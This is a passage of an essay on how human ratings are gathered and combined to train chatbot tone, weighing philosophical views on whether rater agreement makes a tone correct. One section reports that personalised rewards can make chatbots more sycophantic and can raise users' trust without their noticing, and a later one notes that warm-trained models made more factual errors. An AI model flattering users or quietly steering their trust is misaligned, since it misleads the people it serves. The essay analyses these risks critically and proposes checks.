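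PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, links participants' scores for chatbot replies to a survey about their backgrounds and how they want chatbots to behave. The participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations. They scored replies in their own chats, so two participants rarely judged the same reply. If one gives a warm reply 90 and another gives a different warm reply 40, they may differ in taste, or the second reply may have been worse. Some participants also gave the same reply very different scores on different occasions, so a single score is an unreliable guide to a person's lasting taste.

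*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons, or about 55 per person. Its creators had found that different models' replies vary much less than people's preferences do, so they had a model write deliberately contrasting replies to each prompt. This makes the data better suited to finding people with unusual tastes. But the contrasts cover values and style in general, so a developer interested in warmth would have to find the pairs that differ mainly in warmth or collect new ones.

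### Too few ratings from each person

Most users will never give 55 comparisons. The usual solution is to combine a person's own choices with everyone else's:

estimated preference for gentle replies = (her gentle choices + k × the overall share) / (her comparisons + k)

The number k sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from the overall share. Suppose that 60% of all choices favour gentle replies and k is 10. A new user's estimate starts at 60%. If she picks the gentle reply in one of five comparisons, it falls to (1 + 6) / 15, or 47%. If she picks the gentle reply in 10 out of 50, it falls to 27%, close to her actual rate of 20%.

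The developer can choose k by checking which value best predicts choices left out of the calculation. A small k is right if people differ a lot and each person chooses consistently. If most of the differences come from people choosing inconsistently, k should be large, and personal tones may not be worth the trouble. A few well-chosen comparisons also help more than many random ones. Five pairs that differ only in warmth would reveal more about the applicant's taste than 50 pairs in which one reply contains a mistake.

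### Stereotypes

If a chatbot started each new user from the average for her age, sex or nationality instead of the overall share, it would treat her as a typical member of her group until she had given enough feedback to correct it. It would always treat people who give no feedback this way.

The gain in accuracy would probably be small. The largest difference Ali and colleagues reported in how groups judged emotional awareness was equivalent to 59% against 50%. Those are averages, and each group has many people on both sides. They also measure how much awareness people saw in a reply, not how much they wanted.

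Asking a language model to imagine what a type of person would like is even riskier. Rahman and Desai cite research in which models that invented personas tended towards gendered stereotypes about jobs, and other work in which persona descriptions explained little of the variation in people's answers to subjective questions. Grouping raters by the replies they choose avoids some of this, because two people of different ages and nationalities can share a group if they both dislike gushing replies. The groups may still correspond to demographic ones, so developers should check for this.

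### Flattery made to measure

Personalisation could also make sycophancy worse. In a pooled dataset, some raters may reward a chatbot for telling users they are right, but others may mark it down. A chatbot trained only on the ratings of one person who likes being told she is right gets no such correction, and can become more agreeable to her over time.

The travel experiment gives a reason to take this seriously even when the chatbot's content doesn't change. Rahman and Desai describe a personality match as a possible "trust slider", which could raise people's trust without their noticing. Their evidence for that effect is thin, since the match barely predicted trust once they had controlled for the version. They also acknowledge that a personality prompt may also produce praise and flattery, so they can't attribute their results to personality alone. Still, a company that earns more when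 people return has a motive to look for such an effect. Rahman and Desai suggest that users should be able to see and override any adaptation, and that chatbots giving medical or financial advice might deliberately match their users less closely.

A developer can limit the damage by personalising only part of the reward:

reward = accuracy (the same for everyone) + tone (depends on the user)

An applicant who likes warmth would then get a kinder explanation of the same funder rules. This works only if the tone score gives no credit for agreement. Otherwise, the user-specific part will bring the flattery back. The developer can check for this by repeating the false-belief test at every tone setting. If the tone adapts automatically, the test should start with a simulated user who rewards agreement for several weeks, because a new account would show only the default tone.

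## Whether agreement makes a judgement of tone correct

A developer who seats a jury or learns one user's taste is still trusting people's judgements of tone. She could have three different reasons for trusting them when they agree:

- The evidence claim: one reply has the better tone for reasons that don't depend on the vote, and agreement is a sign of which reply that is.
- The constitution claim: having the better tone just means being the reply that suitable people would agree on in suitable conditions.
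- The decision claim: the chatbot needs some tone, and following the raters is a workable way to choose one, whether or not any choice is correct.

She could hold any of these views and train on the same labels, so the difference is easy to miss until raters disagree. Suppose a panel of five raters votes three to two for the gentle reply to the grant applicant. A year later, a new panel votes three to two for the brisk reply.

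| | First vote, 3–2 for the gentle reply | Later vote, 3–2 for the brisk reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence claim | The gentle reply is slightly more likely to be better | The two votes cancel out |
| Constitution claim | Nothing follows until we know how suitable people in general would respond | A panel was unsuitable or unrepresentative, or people's responses have changed |
| Decision claim | Train on the gentle reply | Train on the brisk reply from now on |

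On the evidence claim, we can calculate what a vote is worth. Suppose each rater independently recognises the better tone 60% of the time, and either reply was equally likely to be better before the vote. Then:

odds that the gentle reply is better = (0.6 / 0.4)^(votes for gentle − votes for brisk)

The odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead, the difference between the two vote counts. A 3–2 vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, the same as the developer would have got from asking one rater. A 5–0 vote gives 88%. The later panel's vote brings the lead to zero, so she knows no more than she did at the start.

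Under the constitution claim, whether a judgement of tone is correct depends on how suitable people in general would respond, so five people can't settle it. Small panels drawn from a closely divided population often disagree with each other, so the reversal may be due only to who was picked.

Under the decision claim, neither panel made a mistake, just as a parliament can repeal its predecessor's law without either having miscounted the votes. But then the developer can't cite the panel's vote as proof that the gentle reply was better for the applicant.

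### Hume's standard of taste

The best defence of relying on agreement is that warmth consists in how people respond to a reply. If suitable readers find a reply warm, it's hard to say what they could have got wrong about its warmth.

David Hume worked out a defence of this kind for art and literature in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He first considers the view that all tastes are equal. On this view, a belief can be false because it refers to something outside itself, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so "all sentiment is right". A thousand people could then have different feelings about a poem without any of them being mistaken.

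Hume thinks nobody applies this view consistently. Someone who ranked the poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as the peak of Teneriffe. He thinks tastes seem equal only when the works are close in quality. Raters can likewise reasonably disagree about whether the gentle or the brisk reply is better, but we would question the judgement of a rater who preferred a reply that mocked the applicant.

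His solution is to accept that beauty exists only in the mind, but not to count every mind equally. He compares it to colour. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's real colour, even if colour is only an appearance, and we don't consult a man with jaundice. The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of good critics, who need five qualities:

| Hume's requirement | What it could mean for a rater |
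|---|---|
| Delicacy | She notices when a sympathetic sentence sounds canned |
| Practice | She has judged many replies, and reads each one more than once |
| Comparison | She knows how much better or worse a reply could be |
| Freedom from prejudice | She judges from the applicant's position instead of her own |
| Good sense | She keeps in mind what the reply is for |

Hume's requirement that a judge be practised is especially relevant to chatbots. He warns that people think hurriedly on a first reading, and that a showy kind of beauty pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. Flattery fits this description well, and a quick thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

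Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other finds it good apart from a hint of iron. People laugh at both until they empty the barrel and find a key on a leather thong. A developer can sometimes look for similar evidence to check a rater's judgement. If one rater calls a reply canned and four find it touching, she can search the chatbot's logs, where she may find the same sentence in thousands of other replies. That would show that the one rater had noticed something real, though it wouldn't prove the other four wrong.

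The story also helps answer the objection that we can't recognise good judges by their liking for good replies unless we already know which replies are good. Hume answers that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact. A developer can test whether a rater spots reused sentences, for instance, without first deciding how warm a reply should be.

The prejudices of whoever picks the judges are harder to keep out of the process. Hume considered Addison's superiority to Bunyan as obvious as Milton's to Ogilby, yet today more people probably read *The Pilgrim's Progress* than anything by Addison. He also assumed that crude paintings would impress "a peasant or Indian". A developer who hires only raters with refined taste may end up choosing people whose taste resembles her own.

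Hume argues that time corrects for prejudice. His example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London 2,000 years later, when any local fashion would have passed. No chatbot's tone has been tested over such a long period, and OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's several times in under two years.

Hume also limits his standard. Where tastes differ and neither side is at fault, he writes, "we seek in vain for a standard". For example, a reader may love Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and one person enjoys concise writing while another enjoys ornament. A preference for gentle or brisk advice looks very much like one of these differences. So Hume's argument supports trusting a panel of good raters when they agree that a reply is mocking or canned, but it doesn't support treating a 3–2 vote between two decent replies as proof that one is correct.

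It is unclear which of the three claims Hume held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that his old-fashioned terms can be read in conflicting ways. His comparison with colour suggests that the critics' response makes a work beautiful, but the wine story suggests that they detect something already there, since the key was in the barrel before anyone tasted the wine.

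### Warmth as a response

Philosophers call a truth response-dependent if it depends on how people would respond. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (Lillehammer, 1999) applies the term to truths about people's reasons for acting, which on this view depend on how they would respond in favourable circumstances. People's actual responses can still be wrong, because circumstances are often unfavourable.

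Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as anything that people like us would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. On this definition, a reply has a good tone if and only if we would value its tone under those conditions.

Lewis recognises that the definition raises further questions, and a developer has to answer several of them before she can collect a single rating:

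- What counts as valuing a reply? A user may enjoy flattery and wish that she didn't.
- Which conditions are ideal? The applicant might feel differently about a reassuring reply once she has learned that it was false.
- Who are "we"? In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowdworkers' ratings matched those of the people seeking support better than experts' ratings did, so the choice of judges can change the answer.

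Another problem arises if suitable people still respond differently in ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this nonconvergence and describes it as a recurring difficulty for theories like Lewis's. If the 3–2 split reflects nonconvergence, a defender of the constitution claim has three main options.

She can accept that neither tone is better, which is roughly Hume's view of blameless differences. She can narrow "we" to the people who agree, but anyone can produce agreement by excluding those who disagree. Or she can take the relativist view that the gentle reply is right for people like the three who preferred it, and the brisk one for people like the two who preferred that.

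Relativism fits the case for personal tones well, but it gives raters a smaller role. If the right tone for the applicant depends on how she would respond under good conditions, then agreement among five strangers doesn't make a tone right for her. Their agreement is only evidence of how she would respond, and weak evidence if people vary a lot.

### Against one true label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, the computer scientists Aroyo and Welty (2015) dispute the assumption that every item has one correct label. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. In one sentence, patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a particular disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Even experts couldn't reliably identify the relations in the sentences.

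Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement among raters carries information about the sentence being rated. Raters all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one in which doctors short of antibiotics used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, because the second sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease.

They also criticise the usual remedy for low agreement, which is to write more detailed guidelines. In their view this amounts to "perfuming the agreement scores", because annotators have to give answers they may not believe. They cite guidelines from 2002 that told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as placing her there.

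Their alternative, crowd truth, keeps the number of people who chose each answer. An item's clarity is the count for the most popular answer divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If we apply this to tone, a 3–2 vote scores:

3 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.83

A unanimous vote scores 1 and an even split scores 0.71. In their experiments, the pattern of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence, so a panel of five would probably be too small. They also recommend collecting new labels as views change. They suggest that annotators might have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

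Later researchers have taken up the criticism. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) argues that majority voting enforces consensus and hides ambiguity in the data. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025, narrowing almost 31,000 records to about 3,000. They describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

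The best reply is that agreement can still matter even though, as Aroyo and Welty have shown, some questions have several reasonable answers. They write that truth outside mathematics is "most closely related to agreement and consensus". They also label a worker as low quality if she consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. This rule protects minorities better than the Dawid-Skene method does, because two dissenters who agree with each other aren't labelled low quality. But it could still exclude a lone rater who has the delicacy of taste Hume describes.

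Their examples also mix uncertainty about what a sentence means, as in the one about DDT, with uncertainty about facts, such as whether antibiotics cure typhus. A change in what people called bin Laden doesn't show that both labels were true. The applicant's message may be ambiguous like the DDT sentence. If raters disagree because they can't tell whether she is upset or in a hurry, there may be a right answer that they would agree on with more information.

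### What a dissenter may know

The philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers lose knowledge when they suppress disagreement. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for excluding relevant disagreement, or reducing its influence, in some part of a system's development. Majority voting can do this, and so can recruiting similar raters or reporting only the combined labels.

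They value dissent partly because a dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. For example, an evaluator might spot a privacy risk because she knows of other data that someone could combine with a chatbot's answer, but a majority vote would discard her warning as an outlier. People who expect disagreement also tend to look harder for evidence and give better reasons. In socially similar groups, members may keep doubts to themselves and create an illusion of consensus.

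Disagreement also affects how confident anyone should be in the result. Fazelpour and Fleisher call it higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a judgement is. By the same reasoning, agreement counts for more when people agree for different reasons. If one rater likes the gentle reply for its wording, another because she once missed a deadline herself, and a third because it still gives the practical advice first, their agreement is more convincing than if all three had just noticed the word "sorry".

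Raters usually work alone and submit a label without a reason, so they can't learn from one another. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking raters to justify their labels and letting them respond to opposing views. In a 3–2 vote, a justification like "she may have only ten minutes to save her application" deserves more weight than "I wasn't really sure".

A defender of majority labels can reply that most dissent isn't like the privacy warning. Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that minority views deserve preserving only when the disagreement is relevant, but developers often can't tell in advance which disagreement is. Discussion also has a drawback, because raters who have persuaded one another no longer provide independent evidence.

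The argument supports dissenters because they may know something the majority doesn't, so it also works best when knowledge bears on the judgement, and less well for matters of taste. Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only for subjective tasks, and give examples from medicine and security. If two raters simply dislike being comforted by software, they haven't found an error in the majority's reasoning. The reason to respect their preference is then fairness, which Fazelpour and Fleisher also value but mostly leave aside.

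### Preferences as clues

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as what a chatbot should satisfy. A preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons, which may involve richer ideas such as honesty, humour or helpfulness. Two raters can choose the same gentle reply, one because it is kind and the other because it is clearer, and they could disagree on the next pair if the kinder reply is less clear.

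They suggest that people construct a preference in stages. A rater first judges each reply on several values, such as kindness and usefulness. She then weighs these values against one another, if she can, and chooses. Sometimes the values have no common scale, so neither reply is better and the two aren't equally good either. Forcing her to choose hides this, and taking the majority of several raters' forced choices hides it further.

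Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe their own data. OpenAI's contractors were judging whether replies met standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not reporting what they wanted for themselves. On this account, the standard is what matters, and ratings help a model learn it. A chatbot should follow the norms of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those norms. They would include respecting a user's values and not manipulating her.

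They warn against confusing a procedure for making decisions with a standard of rightness. A developer can use voting because it is cheap and fairly reliable without believing that votes make a tone good. This is a sensible version of the decision claim, but she then needs another way to check whether the procedure works.

An obvious objection is that if people have to negotiate the norms of a good assistant, agreement about norms has replaced agreement about replies, and people can share a bias about norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. They also allow developers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but then somebody has to work out what those norms are.

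Hume warns that agreement on principles may be only apparent. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation and coldness, because the words themselves express praise or blame, but critics disagree when they turn to particular works. Similarly, nearly everyone will agree that a chatbot should be kind without being cloying, but they may disagree about whether a particular gentle reply is kind or cloying. The developer will then need raters again to judge the reply.

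Still, negotiated norms can give a developer a reason to reject a reply that all five raters liked, which ratings of single replies can't do. An example is a rule that the chatbot should never comfort people with false information.

### A voting rule is a choice of values

Social choice theorists argue that even if every rating is sincere and well informed, someone has to choose how to combine the ratings, and that choice involves values that don't come from the ratings themselves.

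Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI system's do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not specify the weights. Suppose that the three raters in the majority value the gentle reply at 6 and the brisk one at 5, while the other two value the gentle reply at 1 and the brisk one at 5. With equal weights, the brisk reply wins by 25 to 20, although it lost the vote. The gentle reply wins only if each dissenter's weight is less than three eighths of a majority member's, because choosing it over the brisk reply gains the majority 3 points in total and loses the dissenters 8.

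Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Others would give more weight to the people most at risk of harm, or put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such rules may often be better for judgements of harm, partly because the people affected tend to know more about the harm. They also doubt that anyone can compare two people's utilities without making a further moral judgement.

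Majorities can also contradict themselves, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose that there are three replies and three raters:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes sympathy | Very warm | Moderately warm | Brisk |
| Likes moderation | Moderately warm | Brisk | Very warm |
| Dislikes half-hearted sympathy | Brisk | Very warm | Moderately warm |

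By two votes to one, the raters prefer the very warm reply to the moderately warm one, the moderately warm reply to the brisk one, and the brisk reply to the very warm one. If a better tone were simply the one that a majority preferred, the ranking would be circular, and every reply would be worse than one of the others. This is a serious problem for a crude version of the constitution claim. Hume's version avoids it only if good judges mostly agree.

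A defender of the decision claim can accept all of this. Nobody can combine ratings without a rule, and refusing to combine them leaves the choice to the developer. With only two replies, the group's preferences cannot form a circle, and when everyone prefers the same reply, most reasonable rules choose it. The critique applies mainly to developers who present the result of a vote as a neutral measurement.

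### Agreement for the wrong reason

Raters can agree because they share a bias, and this makes unanimity much less impressive than it looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all five raters relied on the same shortcut, such as taking length for care, and that this shortcut picks the better tone only half the time. Otherwise, each rater is independently right 60% of the time, as before. If the panel votes 5–0 for the gentle reply:

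1. The chance of this vote if the gentle reply is better is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6⁵ = 0.162.
2. The chance of the same vote if the brisk reply is better is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ = 0.108.
3. If either reply was equally likely to be better beforehand, the chance that the gentle reply is better is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.108), or 60%.

Without the possible shortcut it would have been 88%. The unanimous vote is now no more informative than a 3–2 vote, which raters who all used the shortcut couldn't have produced. A unanimous panel of 20 would be worth almost nothing, because 20 independent raters with 60% accuracy would hardly ever agree. The shortcut would be a far more likely explanation. (Unanimity is less suspicious on easy pairs. If each rater were right 95% of the time, a 5–0 vote would still give 88%.)

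Guidelines can have the same effect by design, because raters who follow a company's definition of warmth agree only on how to apply it. Whether the definition is good depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it, and another 100 raters wouldn't improve that judgement. The developer could show the same replies to people who have never seen the guidelines.

A supporter of the constitution claim might object to the word "bias". If a good tone is whatever suitable people would like, and they all like long replies, then long replies have a good tone. But this defence covers only preferences that people would keep under better conditions. Suppose raters prefer a reply that assures the applicant that an apology will save her application. If they drop that preference on learning the funder's rules, it was a mistake by their own standards. If they know that a long reply contains nothing extra and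 still enjoy its length, the supporter can reasonably call that preference a taste.

The objection is therefore strongest against the panels that developers use. Raters who see one message for a minute and cannot check the facts are far from working under Lewis's ideal conditions or being Hume's good critics.

### Seeming warm and being right to be warm

"This reply seems warm" and "this reply should be warm" are different judgements, and agreement supports the first much better than the second.

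Whether a reply seems warm depends almost entirely on how people respond to it, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of warmth. If a large, varied group of users reads a reply carefully and finds it warm, it would be strange to say they are all wrong. They could still differ from the developer's intended users, and they might change their minds after seeing the same sentence 50 times. But the remedy is still to collect people's responses, either from different users or from the same users later.

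Whether a reply should be warm doesn't depend only on how people react to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes theories on which a thing has value if it merits a certain attitude, rather than merely causing it. For example, something is fearsome if it is fitting to fear it. A realistic rubber snake frightens most people who come across it, but it isn't fearsome. Similarly, a false assurance might comfort the applicant without giving her a good reason to feel comforted.

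These theories hold that things are valuable because it is fitting to value them. Common sense suggests instead that it is fitting to value things because they are valuable, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. If it is fitting for the applicant to take comfort in a reply because the reply is kind and true, then kindness and truth seem to be what make it good. This leads back towards the evidence claim, on which raters are trying to recognise something that doesn't depend on their votes.

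Several things bear on whether the applicant should get the gentle reply, and agreement among raters helps with some more than others:

| Consideration | How far agreement helps |
|---|---|
| Would she find the reply comforting? | A good deal, if the raters resemble her |
| Does she want comfort from a chatbot? | A little, but it is better to ask her |
| Is what the reply tells her true? | Very little, unless the raters can check |
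| Does training for this tone cause mistakes elsewhere? | Not at all, because raters see only single replies |
| Is it fair to users who dislike this tone? | It shows how many there may be, but not what the developer owes them |

The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained got more facts wrong. A panel could therefore judge the tone of every reply correctly and still approve a training set that made the chatbot less accurate.

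More than one tone may also be right for the reply. Participants in the *Hidden Consensus* study often accepted several replies to the same prompt. If both the gentle and the brisk reply would serve the applicant well, a 3–2 vote is a reasonable way to choose between them, but it doesn't make the brisk one a mistake.

A unanimous panel can be wrong about what the reply should be like if it lacks a relevant fact. The applicant might have told the chatbot an hour earlier that she can't bear sympathy, in a message the raters never saw. This kind of error is compatible with all three claims, since people who knew about the message would probably have voted differently. The evidence and constitution claims differ only about a panel that knows everything relevant, judges carefully and still agrees. That panel could still be wrong under the evidence claim, but not under the constitution claim, provided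 that it also represents everyone whose response counts.
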